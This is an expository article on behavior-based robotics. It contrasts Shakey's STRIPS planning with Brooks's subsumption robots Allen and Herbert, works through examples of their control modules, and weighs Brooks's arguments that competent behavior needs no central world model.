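# Behavior-Based Robotics and Apparently Purposeful Behavior Without World Models

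## The planning robot that Brooks argued against, and the terms of the dispute

Behavior-based robotics builds robots from many small control programs, each of which links sensors to motors and performs one task, such as avoiding obstacles. The programs run at the same time, and no central program models the surroundings or makes plans. Rodney Brooks and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the approach in the 1980s around the subsumption architecture, a design in which the programs form layers and higher layers can override signals inside lower ones. Their robots explored rooms and collected soda cans, and appeared purposeful to onlookers. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how much a machine needs to know about the world to appear purposeful.

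Behavior-based robotics was a reaction against an older design, which Brooks (1991) called the sense-model-plan-act framework in *Intelligence Without Reason*. A robot of this kind builds a model of the world from its sensor data, uses the model to make a plan, and then carries out the plan. Brooks gave three examples: Shakey, the best known, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California; the CART at Stanford University; and Hilare in Toulouse.

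### Shakey

SRI worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972. According to the Computer History Museum's *Shakey*, it was the first mobile robot to reason about its actions, though not a practical tool. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), which reprints the main parts of the project's technical reports, describes a rack of electronics on wheels, with a movable head that carried a television camera and an optical range finder. "Cat whiskers", springy coils around the robot's edge, closed a switch when they touched something, and a bar at the front let it push boxes. It had no arm. Radio links connected it to a large computer, which did nearly all the computing.

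The robot operated in seven rooms with eight doors and several boxes about two feet high. The SRI team designed this environment to suit its sensors. They painted the boxes plain red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and ran a dark molding along the foot of the light-colored walls. They first used black paint, which gave the camera the strongest contrast, but it reflected too little light for the range finder, so they changed to red.

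The model was a list of statements in predicate calculus, a formal logical notation. The statements recorded facts such as which room a box was in, which rooms a door joined, the robot's position in feet, and the likely error in that position. At the start of one experiment, the list had 170 statements. Nearly all the other programs communicated through the model. For example, a camera routine that found a box added it to the model, and a movement routine checked the model to see whether a door was open.

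A program named STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) did the planning. It described each of the robot's actions in three parts: the conditions that must hold beforehand, the statements that stop being true afterward, and the statements that become true. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) give a small example in which the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, a door joins the rooms, and the task is to get a box into room 1.

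1. STRIPS tries to prove from the model that a box is already in room 1, and fails.
2. It searches for an action that would supply the missing statement and finds "push through door". That action requires the robot and the box to be in the same room, so this requirement becomes a new goal.
3. The model has the box in room 2 and the robot in room 1. STRIPS searches again and finds "go through door", whose conditions the model already meets.
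4. It applies the two actions in order to copies of the model. After "go through door" the robot is in room 2. After "push through door" the robot and the box are both in room 1, and the goal statement follows.

All of this happens before the robot moves. STRIPS finds the plan by searching through the copies of the model, which describe hypothetical worlds.

Another program, PLANEX, then ran the plan one action at a time and checked the model before each step. In one filmed experiment, the task was to block a doorway with a box two rooms away from the robot. The experimenters secretly put an extra box in front of a door on the planned route. A camera routine found the path blocked, another routine measured the new box and entered it in the model as BOX3, and PLANEX sent the robot through a different room. PLANEX did not need to call STRIPS again because STRIPS had stored the plan with blanks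 in place of particular rooms and doors, so PLANEX only had to fill them in differently.

The planning was impressive but very slow. Fikes and colleagues timed STRIPS at about three minutes for a four-step plan and about fourteen minutes for a seven-step plan. Reusing pieces of old plans cut the time for one six-step plan from nearly ten minutes to under four. Moravec (1998) wrote in *Shakey the robot* that on a very good day the robot could form and carry out block-pushing plans over a period of hours. In *Shakey*, a retrospective by Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), Edward Feigenbaum guessed that the robot traveled less than one kilometer in its whole life.

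Brooks wrote that robots of this type spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting. SRI's timings suggest that planning also took considerable time, at least for Shakey. Some of the slowness was due to the computers of the time. The project's first computer had less main memory than most laptops in 2017 had in cache, the small, fast memory on the processor chip. Slowness alone is therefore a weak argument against the design, since faster computers would have eliminated much of it.

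### Noise and moving people

A deeper difficulty is that the planner relies only on the model. If the range finder mismeasures a distance, the model contains a false statement, and STRIPS will produce a valid plan for a model that does not match the room. Errors also accumulated because Shakey estimated its position by counting its motors' steps, and each movement made the estimate a little worse.

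The first complete version of the robot was finished in 1969. Its software translated each plan directly into a series of motor commands and never checked progress along the way, so "the slightest inaccuracy or error" brought the whole system down (Raphael, 1972, *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*). Long plans were the most vulnerable. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and nothing corrects a failure. A seven-step plan would then succeed about 70 percent of the time, and a 19-step plan, a length STRIPS reached in one series of tests, would succeed about 38 percent of the time.

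The second version, which used PLANEX, was much better. It stored an estimate of its own position error, increased the estimate after every movement, and, when the estimate grew too large, photographed a door jamb or a corner to work out where it was. The sense-model-plan-act design can therefore cope with noise by measuring again and correcting the model.

That remedy works only if the corrected model stays correct long enough to use, and a moving person can quickly make it wrong again. Someone walking at one meter per second covers 180 meters in the three minutes that STRIPS took to produce a four-step plan. The software could not predict this movement because its action descriptions covered only what the robot could do. Worse, the model listed the contents of six of the seven rooms as fully known, and that entry helped determine when the camera looked for unexpected objects. If a visitor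 stepped into one of those six rooms, the robot might first have detected them when one of its whiskers touched them.

Raphael wrote in 1972 that the SRI team had so far worked only in a static setting where the robot was the sole active element, and that they planned to study changing environments "very soon". The project ended that year. According to Brooks, nobody ever extended any of the early robots to handle changing environments. Shakey came closest when a person, called a "gremlin", moved a block while the robot was not looking, usually once in a run of many hours. Even the sun's movement made the CART fail, because the shifting shadows disrupted the program that estimated its position.

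### Policy, reactive controller, planning

Three terms are necessary for stating what Brooks proposed instead, and people often blur them.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as

a_t ~ π(· | h_t, g)

Here h_t is everything the agent has observed and done up to time t, g is the task, and the rule π assigns a probability to each action a_t the agent could take next. Anything that acts has a policy in this sense, whatever goes on inside it.

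Reactive control and planning are two ways to produce a policy. A reactive controller chooses each action from current sensor readings and at most a little stored state, without predicting the results of alternatives. A planning system forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates their predicted consequences, and acts on the result, as STRIPS did with its hypothetical rooms.

A robot that plans and one that does not can differ internally and still behave the same way. A designer could run a planner in advance for every situation a robot will meet, store only the answers in a table, and remove the planner. The robot would then behave exactly as if it planned, but without predicting anything, so watching a robot act sensibly tells us little about how it chooses its actions.

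Real machines also mix planning and reaction. Shakey's reflex to stop rolling when a whisker touched something was purely reactive. Its middle layer of software also looks reactive, because each routine was a table of conditions and actions, and the program performed the action beside the first condition that held. But the conditions referred to the robot's world model, so an error in the model could cause the wrong reaction until a sensor reading corrected the model. The corresponding rules in Brooks's robots took their input far more directly from the sensors.

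### Three things called a world model

"World model" is the most troublesome of these terms. In an introduction dated October 2026, Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that people apply it to, among other things, models that predict the effects of actions, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Some researchers treat a policy as implicitly containing a model. Zhu defines the term broadly as a learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Read literally, this definition excludes Shakey's 170 statements, because people typed them in.

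For the dispute about Brooks's robots, three meanings need to be kept apart, and a household thermostat can illustrate them all.

A simple thermostat is a reactive controller. It contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room warms, and when the strip has bent far enough, it breaks a circuit and the boiler stops. The bend is internal state that varies with the world, and an engineer could work out the temperature by measuring it. But the strip holds no description of the house and no prediction of what would happen if the boiler ran for another hour.

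Suppose the manufacturer adds a memory chip with a floor plan that lists the rooms, the radiator that heats each one, and which rooms face north. This floor plan is an explicit world model, a description that a designer stored for other parts of the system to use. Such a model can be accurate and complete without predicting anything.

Finally, suppose the device stores how likely each indoor temperature is half an hour later, given the current temperature and boiler setting. This is a predictive world model, which in general gives the probability of each next state s′ for each action a in each state s, written p(s′ | s, a). The thermostat can use this model to plan when to start the boiler, without needing a floor plan of the house. It can compare starting at five with starting at six and choose the later time if the house will still be warm by seven.

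Shakey had all three. The states of its whisker switches varied with the world, its list of statements was an explicit model, and the action descriptions in STRIPS were a simple predictive model in which each action had one certain outcome. Because one robot combined them, it was easy to suppose that they belong together.

An implicit world model is information about how the world works that someone can recover from a system's behavior or internal activity, though nobody built it in as a model. If a thermostat had learned its boiler settings by trial and error, and an engineer could work out from those settings how fast the house loses heat, the thermostat would have an implicit model of the house. Part of the dispute is whether this should count as having a model at all.

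### Two questions and four views

The main question is how much world modeling purposeful-looking behavior requires. The answer depends on which of the three meanings is at stake and on how varied the behavior has to be. A second question is whether many layers of a robot can plan together when no single layer plans, or whether they only produce behavior that looks like planning from outside.

There are four competing answers. Brooks held that a robot can act competently in a changing world without a central model of it, because it can sense what it needs when it needs it. Critics of purely reactive control reply that this works only while the robot can sense the relevant facts, and that to act on something hidden, past or future, a robot has to represent it internally. A more philosophical view is that purposes and models are descriptions an observer applies to a system because they help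 to predict it, so they may apply even to a very simple mechanism. The most recent view, based on mathematical theorems, is that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not anyone intended it to.

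## How the subsumption architecture controls a robot

Brooks got the idea for his alternative from insects. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019), he spent much of a month in Thailand in December 1984 watching them hunt, feed and dodge his hand. Some had only about 100,000 neurons, and Brooks doubted that such a small brain could do the mathematics he was then programming into robots. He concluded that insects must organize their behavior differently.

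Brooks's first robot to use the subsumption architecture was Allen, named after the AI researcher Allen Newell. It looked like an upside-down trash can on wheels, about 17 inches across and 30 inches high. Twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes, formed a ring around its body, and two cameras sat on top. Its three wheels steered together, so it could turn almost on the spot. Like Shakey, Allen did most of its computing on a separate machine. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a radio link to that machine, while *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987) describes a cable.

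Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture in a 1986 paper. He did not name the robot it described until *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), where he identified it as Allen.

### Levels of competence

Brooks objected that every stage of a sense-model-plan-act system has to exist before the robot can run at all, and that changing one stage often means changing its neighbors. He divided the problem instead by what the robot should visibly be able to do, and listed eight levels of competence:

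- Level 0: avoid touching objects, whether they move or not.
- Level 1: wander about without hitting anything.
- Level 2: explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.
- Level 3: build a map and plan routes with it.
- Level 4: detect changes in the "static" surroundings.
- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks that involve them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans that change the world in a desired way.
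- Level 7: reason about how objects behave, and revise plans to suit.

The designer builds a complete control system for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and leaves it unchanged, then adds the level 1 layer on top. Level 1 can read data from inside level 0 and insert its own messages there, while level 0 keeps running with no information about the layer above. Brooks expected the robot to work as soon as the first layer was finished, and he expected the lower layers to still produce sensible results if a higher layer failed to produce anything in time.

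By 1986 he had built levels 0 and 1 and most of level 2. Levels 3 to 7 were only plans.

### Modules and messages

Each layer consists of small programs, or modules, that send one another messages along fixed connections, which Brooks called wires. Each module is a finite state machine, which means it is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to another when a message arrives or a timer runs out. It can also hold a few variables. Sixteen states were more than enough for every module Brooks had written.

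There are four kinds of state. In one kind the module sends a message, in another it updates a variable, in a third it tests a condition and branches, and in the last it waits for a message or a timer. The Avoid module, which Brooks printed in full, uses all four:

1. Avoid waits until it has received both a force, which summarizes nearby obstacles, and a heading, which is the direction some other module wants to go.
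2. It adds the two together and stores the result.
3. It tests whether the result exceeds a threshold of 1.0. If not, it goes back to waiting.
4. If so, it converts the result into a motor command, sends the command and goes back to waiting.

Every input to a module holds only one message. A new message overwrites the old one, whether or not the module has read it. The sender gets no acknowledgment, and Brooks said that messages get lost "quite often".

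Keeping only the latest message suits sensor readings. If three forces arrive while Avoid is busy, Avoid reads only the third. The first two described a room that has since changed, and discarding them prevents a backlog of old readings. The scheme would work less well for other jobs, such as counting doorways, where losing a single message would make the count wrong.

The modules also share no memory, so Allen has nothing like the common model that linked Shakey's programs. Each module can use only the inputs that arrive on its own wires and the data it has stored itself.

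*Model-driven engineering approach to design and implementation of robot control system* (2013) criticizes Brooks's original paper for introducing its concepts informally, without defining them in detail. This criticism is partly fair. Brooks gave an exact rule for how a waiting module reacts to messages, but he wrote only that two overriding messages reaching the same input are "essentially OR-ed together".

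### Suppression and inhibition

A higher layer takes control through extra wires into the layers below, and these wires work in two ways.

In suppression, a message on the suppressing wire replaces a module's normal input and blocks normal messages for a set time. Avoid, a level 1 module, controls the robot this way by sending commands to the input of Turn, the level 0 module that steers. Each command blocks the ones that level 0 would otherwise send there. In the listing, the block lasts 20 seconds.

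In inhibition, a message on the inhibiting wire blocks a module's output for a set time without replacing it. Allen's exploring layer uses inhibition to stop the robot from wandering off while it looks for somewhere to go.

When the blocking time is long, a higher module that fails after sending one message still keeps the module it overrode cut off until the time runs out. Brooks reported in 1990 that his group had since shortened the period to two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of their robots. A higher layer then had to keep sending messages to stay in control, and lost control almost at once if it stopped.

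Overriding can also disable a function the robot needs. Brooks (1985), a memo also titled *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, describes an earlier version of the design. In that version, a level 2 module named Grabber blocked several lower modules while it took over the motors, and for about two seconds the robot could not avoid an approaching object. The 1986 version does not include Grabber.

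### The three layers, module by module

Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things. Its Sonar module discards invalid readings from the twelve sensors and turns the rest into a map of each obstacle's direction and distance from the robot. If the map shows anything directly ahead, the Collide module sends a halt message, whether or not the robot is moving. The Feelforce module treats each obstacle on the map as if it pushed the robot away with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds these forces together. When the total force is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to move in its direction.

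Two more modules, Turn and Forward, drive the wheels. Turn rotates the robot on the spot and then triggers Forward, which rolls it ahead and stops early if a halt message arrives. Turn ignores new commands until the movement ends. Allen therefore moves in short steps, each a turn followed by a roll.

With level 0 alone, the robot moves to an open space and stays there until something comes near.

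Level 1 adds two modules. Wander produces a random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid takes that heading, adds the force from Feelforce and sends the result to Turn in place of Runaway's command. The robot roughly follows Wander's heading while steering around obstacles. Collide is unchanged and still stops the robot if something appears right in front of it.

Level 2 gives the robot a destination. The Status module reports whether the robot is busy and, after each step, how far the wheels have turned. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook blocks Wander and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Look rejects poor candidates and passes an acceptable one to Pathplan as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. Integrate adds up the robot's movements since the search began. Pathplan compares that total with the goal and sends Avoid a heading for the remaining travel.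 This heading suppresses the random ones from Wander. Once the robot is close enough to the goal, Pathplan stops.

Brooks intended the robot to search with its two cameras, but that module was unfinished in 1986, so the robot used a sonar-based corridor finder instead.

The layers are not fully independent. Avoid depends on Feelforce, a level 0 module, so changing the repulsion formula to improve Runaway also changes how the robot wanders and explores. The design of a lower layer can also depend on a higher one. In the 1985 version, the level 0 motor module had a status output that only level 2 used, and Brooks listed this among the things he was "not completely happy" with. It is hard to build a lower layer once and never change it if the designer has to foresee what later layers will need.

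Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) quotes a stronger version of this complaint from Hartley, who had worked with the architecture. Hartley wrote that designers cannot develop the layers separately because upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, and that a small change near the bottom can force a redesign of the whole controller. This criticism concerns subsumption as an engineering method, not the quality of the resulting behavior.

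### A person in the way

An example trip shows how the modules work. Allen is standing idle, and the most distant point its sonars can detect is six meters straight ahead. The distances are made up, but the order of events follows Brooks's description.

1. Status reports that the robot is idle. After a few seconds Whenlook blocks Wander, resets Pathplan and Integrate, and starts the search.
2. Look passes the result to Pathplan: turn by zero degrees, travel six meters.
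3. Pathplan sends a heading to Avoid. With no obstacle nearby, the heading passes through almost unchanged, and the robot starts to roll.
4. Two meters along, a person steps into the robot's path. Collide finds an object dead ahead and sends a halt message, and Forward stops the wheels.
5. Integrate adds the two meters to its total. Pathplan sends a heading for the remaining four meters, which still points straight ahead, because Pathplan receives no information about the person.
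6. Avoid adds this heading to the push from the obstacles and gets a new direction.

Arbitrary units are enough to work out the last step. Let each obstacle push with a force of 1/distance², and write every force as a pair of numbers, the first for forward and the second for left. The person is one meter ahead and pushes the robot back with a force of (−1, 0). A cabinet one meter to the left pushes it right, with a force of (0, −1). If the heading pulls forward with a strength of 3, the sum is

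(3, 0) + (−1, 0) + (0, −1) = (2, −1)

This force points about 27 degrees to the right. Its size is about 2.2, above the threshold of 1.0, so Avoid sends the command and the robot veers right.

The robot makes the rest of the detour by repeating the sum. Suppose the person stands still, the pull stays at 3 and always points at the goal, and the robot rolls half a meter between sums. After the first half meter, the robot is closer to the person, so the push is stronger and the sum points 67 degrees to the right of the original line. The next two sums point 27 and 9 degrees to the right. By then the robot is level with the person, and half a meter later the sum points 6 degrees to the left, back toward the goal.

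An onlooker would see a robot go around somebody and return to its course. The robot's path came from five separate sums, each of which used only the current obstacles and the remaining distance to the goal. No module planned the route or recorded that a person was there.

### Stalling at a wall

The same arithmetic shows how the robot can get stuck. If the cabinet is removed, one object is left a meter ahead and the pull is reduced to 1.5, the forces add up to (0.5, 0). This sum still points forward, but 0.5 is below Avoid's threshold of 1.0, which Brooks set to screen out movements that would take less than a second. Avoid therefore sends no command, and the robot stays where it is. With this pull, the forward force drops below the threshold about 1.4 meters from the object.

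The sum also doesn't steer the robot around the obstacle, because the pull and the push lie on one line and have no sideways part. A flat wall has much the same effect, because the sideways parts of the pushes from its left and right halves cancel.

On Brooks's real robot, sonar errors sometimes led the corridor finder to pick a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot would drive toward the goal until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall nearly balanced, and then stop. Whenlook, which monitors whether the robot is busy, started a new search after a few idle seconds, and the robot set off toward whatever that search found.

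Allen did this without recording the wall or the failure, though to an observer the robot appeared to have given up on one route and planned another. Shakey's software, by contrast, entered an unexpected box in its model before choosing another route. Whenlook responded to idleness whatever its cause, and would have started the same search if the robot had just reached its destination.

If the sonars gave the same false reading twice, the robot could pick the same unreachable place and stall again, because no module stores failed goals. A U-shaped dead end can similarly trap a robot that steers by summed forces. Brooks did not report how often a new search failed to free the robot.

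Whenlook, the module whose timer made the 1986 robot appear persistent, was also a recent addition. In the 1985 version, Pathplan waited for a report of movement before it sent another heading. A stalled robot would have produced no report unless something else moved it, so it could have waited indefinitely.

### What the tests showed

Brooks first tested the design in simulation. The simulated robot's turns and forward movements were each off by up to 5 percent, so a six-meter forward movement could end 30 centimeters short or long. The sonar readings were noisy, and the beams could bounce off several walls before returning. Brooks thought this realism was essential because an easier simulation would have led him to write control programs that did not work.

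With levels 0 and 1 running, the simulated robot wandered through a set of rooms and hit nothing. To test level 2, Brooks replaced the vision module with one that supplied two exact corridor descriptions. The robot followed both corridors, went around a square obstacle, ended near but not exactly on each goal, and went back to wandering.

The physical robot spent a few hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, moving or fixed, though Brooks added that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". With level 0 alone, the robot moved away from whatever was closest, so two people could herd it almost anywhere by choosing where to stand, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. At level 1, it sometimes went a little too far toward an obstacle, and the Runaway module pushed it back. At level 2, it detoured around people who walked in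 front of it and still reached its goal, even when it had to squeeze between obstacles.

The tests are weak evidence, because Brooks gave no number of trips and no success rate, and did not run a planning robot in the same rooms for comparison. Allen's tasks were also much easier than Shakey's, since Allen moved no objects and nobody could give it a task in words or logic. The tests do show that a robot with no central model could move for hours among people, in rooms that, unlike Shakey's, nobody had prepared for it.

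Allen was also much faster than a cart Hans Moravec built at Stanford in the late 1970s. According to MIT Technology Review, the cart stopped to take pictures and plot its next moves, covering a meter every 15 minutes, while Allen could weave through a crowded room and keep up with a slow-walking person. Some established researchers were still unimpressed. When Brooks presented Allen at a conference, one of them whispered to another, "Why is this young man throwing his career away?"

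Brooks also wrote that the robot tolerated poorly calibrated sonars and a wide range of formulas for repulsion. His own revisions give this some support. In the 1985 version, the repulsive force fell with the fifth power of distance, so an object two meters away exerted a force of 1/32, compared with 1/4 in the 1986 version. At half a meter, the forces were 32 and 4. The simulated robot avoided obstacles with the first formula, and the physical robot did so with the second. A reactive controller can tolerate some error because it computes each move from a new reading. If one push is too strong, the robot ends up slightly out of place and computes its next move from there.

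### The models that Allen did have

Allen had a limited model of its surroundings. Its Sonar module produced a map of nearby obstacles, and Brooks later called the repulsive forces the robot's "internal representation". The map comes close to being an explicit world model, since a designer put it there and two modules used it. But it covered only what the sonars could currently detect, and each new reading replaced it. If a person left the room, the next map would omit them without any need for correction.

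Integrate held longer-lasting information. Its running total gave Pathplan the robot's distance from its starting point, which the sonars could not measure. Shakey also used this method, called dead reckoning, but Allen could not detect the error when a wheel slipped. The total restarted from zero at each new search, so an error could spoil one trip but did not carry over to later ones.

Despite its name, the Pathplan module steers by feedback rather than planning as STRIPS did. In the 1985 version, for which Brooks printed the code, Pathplan computes a heading from the goal and the distance covered, sends it, waits for the robot to move, and checks whether the robot is close enough. It never compares two routes or predicts where a route would lead. However, the module needed a stored goal, so the level 2 robot did not respond only to its current surroundings.

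In Brooks's 1986 design, level 3 was to build a map and plan routes with it. He started from the assumptions that map making was "of crucial importance" to a useful robot and that a robot living among people must model the world in three dimensions. He accepted maps but opposed a single central model that every action had to pass through.

Gat goes further and argues that the paper presented subsumption as compatible with the sense-model-plan-act design. In it, Brooks conceded that a single layer might need the traditional stages to some extent, as long as no one set of stages had to serve the whole robot. Gat also recognizes that the layers Brooks built had no such stages and consisted only of small state machines wired together. The robot therefore broke with the older design more clearly than Brooks's argument did. He drew the more radical conclusion later, after his group had built robots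 such as the can-collecting Herbert.

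## Brooks's case that competent behavior needs no central world model

Brooks argued for the more radical conclusion in three papers. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), which he wrote in 1987, makes two claims, one much larger than the other. He defended and extended that paper in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* and *Intelligence Without Reason*.

Brooks concluded from building robots that, at very simple levels of intelligence, explicit representations and models of the world "simply get in the way", and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model. He also hypothesized, more broadly, that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent ...".

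A "unit of abstraction" here is whatever a designer uses to divide a system into parts. Brooks divided his systems into layers by activity, and an activity might still store some information about the world. The hypothesis is therefore milder than the paper's title, because it concerns how to divide up a mind and allows some representation inside the parts.

Brooks's robots bear directly on the first claim, which covers roughly the abilities of insects. The second claim also covers most of what people do, and no robot of the time came close to testing it.

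The comparison with older robots is rough even for the first claim. Brooks wrote that Allen outperformed the Stanford CART on comparable tasks with much less computation, even allowing for their different sensors. He also wrote that Shakey, which had different tasks, could not have done Allen's tasks.

### Why a stored description can be a liability

Brooks's best-known argument is that "the world is its own best model". He argued in 1990 that the world is always exactly up to date and contains every detail there is to know, so a robot that senses it "appropriately and often enough" has little need for a stored copy.

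How often a robot needs to sense depends on how fast things around it move. If something moves at speed v and the robot measures its position every T seconds, the last measurement can be off by up to v × T. For a person walking at one meter per second, a reading once a second allows an error of up to a meter. A reading every 0.04 seconds, the clock period of most of Brooks's robots, reduces that to four centimeters. A planning robot with equally fast sensors would get the same benefit if it could also plan that fast. The argument is also much weaker for walls and doorways, which don't move.

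The other condition, expressed by the word "appropriately", is that the sensors can detect the relevant fact at all. The philosopher David Kirsh and other critics focused their replies on this condition.

Brooks also objected that a central model is a single point of failure for every program that consults it. If separate activities each do their own sensing, a change in the world should disable some of them and leave the rest running. But this protection depends on how much the activities share. All three layers of Brooks's robot Allen relied on the same ring of sonars, so a fault there could have affected everything from avoiding obstacles to choosing a destination. A robot with several separate maps, each made from a different sensor, would have some of this protection while still using models.

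Brooks's third argument was that AI researchers did the difficult part themselves by deciding which facts mattered, which left their programs little to do but search. A program of the period might describe a chair by two facts: a person can sit on it, and a person can stand on it. The right description also depends on the task. In a standard planning exercise, a program must work out how a monkey can reach some bananas by moving a box. The program gets a description of boxes, bananas and what is above what, which is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten.

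This was a strong objection to hand-written models, but it applies less well to learned ones, because the designer no longer has to choose the facts. Quanta Magazine noted in September 2025 that deep neural networks can build internal approximations of their training environments through trial and error.

Brooks also argued that neurons in the human brain perform at most about 1,000 operations per second, so an action that takes half a second leaves time for at most 500 steps in a row. The brain must therefore rely on many neurons working in parallel, with only a short chain of steps from sensing to acting. He also cited patients with finger agnosia, who can fail at simple deliberate tasks with their fingers yet still thread a needle or play the piano well. This suggests that several separate channels control the fingers.

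Such findings are evidence against a single central controller and long chains of reasoning in fast actions. They are weaker evidence against models, since a wide network with few steps could still store a map or predict what will happen next. Brooks concluded fairly cautiously from them that the way the human brain is organized is clearly sufficient for intelligence, but that nobody knows whether it is necessary.

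### Evolution, an ant and a snail

All the arguments so far rest on facts that engineers or biologists can check. Brooks's argument from evolution is closer to an analogy, in which the time an ability took to evolve indicates how hard it is to build.

In Brooks's chronology, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language, expert knowledge and reasoning must be "rather simple" once a creature can move about in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. He therefore argued that AI researchers should begin with movement and perception.

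The chronology supports this less well than it first appears. By Brooks's dates, about 84 percent of the history of life had passed before the first fish, and much of that time went into the chemistry of cells and photosynthesis, which no roboticist needs to reproduce. The remaining figures are still striking, because the period from fish to humans is more than 200 times as long as the period since. But evolution does not work toward a goal. An ability may appear late because earlier animals had no use for it, or because it required an unlikely series of mutations, so its late appearance is weak evidence of how hard it would be to engineer. The argument also does not show whether the animals that perceived and moved so well used internal models to do so.

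Brooks himself raised another objection, that progress may have become fast because evolution had discovered symbols, in which case researchers could skip the slow early stages and start with symbols. He answered that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than his own. This is empirical evidence, but it comes from a handful of machines.

Brooks took his other analogy from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who described an ant walking along a beach. The ant's path looks complicated, but most of the complication comes from the beach, and the ant may be following simple rules. Simon suggested that the same might be true of people. Brooks complained that within two pages Simon had narrowed the study of human behavior to arithmetic puzzles in which letters stand for digits.

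The ant example is a good warning against inferring a complicated controller from a complicated path, but it doesn't support inferring that the controller must be simple. The surroundings also shaped Shakey's detour around an unexpected box, even though Shakey was planning its actions.

Jonathan Connell, who programmed Herbert, gave a more detailed example in his 1989 report on the robot, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*. He used a coastal snail to show how an environment can do part of a controller's work. In simplified form, the snail has three reflexes. It crawls upward. It also crawls away from light, which takes priority over climbing. When it is upside down under water, it crawls toward light instead. Suppose it starts on pale sand on the seabed, a short way from dark rocks.

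1. The snail crawls away from the light and so toward the rocks.
2. At the rock face it starts to climb.
3. It comes to a deep crack, which is darker than the open rock, and crawls in.
4. At the back of the crack it climbs the rear wall and reaches the ceiling, where it is upside down. It now crawls toward the light, which takes it out of the crack, and it continues up the rock.
5. Above the water it enters another crack. The third reflex works only under water, so this time the snail stays, in the area where it feeds.

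Each of the snail's reflexes responds to what it can sense at that moment: slope, light, water and whether it is upside down. The snail has no stored destination and no record of the first crack it came to. An observer might still think that it knew where its food was, tried a crack, found it was the wrong one and moved on.

The route works because the coast is regular. Climbing takes the snail out of the water, and light comes from outside the cracks. If an experimenter put a lamp at the back of the first crack once the snail was on the crack's ceiling, the third reflex would keep the snail inside. Natural selection fitted the reflexes to the coast, much as a designer fits a robot's rules to a building. The snail is evidence that a few reflexes can produce a long and useful journey, but it is only an analogy for robots whose surroundings are less dependable or whose tasks change.

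### Herbert collects a soda can

Herbert, a much more ambitious robot than Allen, was designed to wander around offices at MIT, find empty soda cans on people's desks, pick them up and bring them back to where it had started. Connell's control system had over 40 behaviors running on 24 small processors. Each behavior took its input from sensors and sent its output to a network that resolved conflicts by a fixed order of priority and drove the motors. Unlike Allen's modules, Herbert's behaviors did not pass messages to one another.

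The robot carried 30 infrared sensors for detecting nearby objects, a magnetic compass, and an arm with simple sensors on its hand. Once a second, a laser scanner produced a depth image 256 points wide and 32 high, covering a 60-degree view to a range of about 12 feet.

Herbert's hardware made central control difficult. An ordinary link between processors could carry at most ten 24-bit packets, or 240 bits, per second. At that rate, a single depth image would have taken 34 seconds to send, even at one bit per reading. Herbert's builders got around this by giving the vision processors a special shared memory, but no other part of the robot could have received a detailed picture of the room quickly enough to use it.

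A complete trip went as follows, according to Brooks's descriptions.

1. With an empty hand, the robot wanders. It follows walls, passes through doorways and avoids obstacles.
2. The laser system detects a shape like a soda can, and the behavior connected to it drives the robot until the arm is lined up with the can. It sends no message to the arm.
3. The arm's behaviors monitor the sensors that measure wheel rotation. When the wheels stop, the arm begins to move.
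4. Sensors on the arm locate the can, and the arm moves the hand until there is a finger on either side of it.
5. The can interrupts an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closes.
6. Once the hand has grasped something, the arm retracts.
7. The distance between the fingers now shows that the robot is carrying something. This switches the robot to a different set of navigation rules, which take it home.

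No part of the controller holds this sequence. Each step changes the robot's position or the shape of its hand, and that change triggers a behavior that carries out the next step. Fifteen such behaviors drove the arm, and Brooks reported that they adapted to a wide variety of cluttered desktops.

The arrangement made Herbert flexible in ways that nobody had to program. If a person put a can straight into its hand, the fingers would close, the arm would retract and the robot would head home, skipping the first four steps. A controller following a fixed list of steps would have needed a special rule for this. If the can fell out on the way back, the fingers would no longer be a can's width apart, and the robot should return to its outbound rules and start searching again.

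Each behavior could run at the wrong time, because it responded to a sign that usually accompanied the right situation but could also occur without it. The beam between the fingers detected any object, so Herbert would have grasped a pen just as readily as a can. The wheels usually stopped because the robot was in front of a can, but they could also stop because a person was in the way.

The return journey shows most clearly how Herbert managed without a map. One of its rules, which Brooks gave as an example, was to turn left when passing through a door southbound. Suppose Herbert's home is at the east end of a corridor with offices along its north side. Herbert travels west along the corridor and turns into an office. With a can in its hand, it leaves the office heading south, turns left, and is then heading east toward home. Herbert uses its compass to find its direction and its fingers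 to detect when it has a can and should go back.

The rule works only because home lies to the east. Connell had fitted Herbert's rules to the offices, and someone could work out part of the floor plan from them. Herbert used no map, but its controller contained information about the building, which Connell had put there in the form of rules.

### How well Herbert worked, and what it remembered

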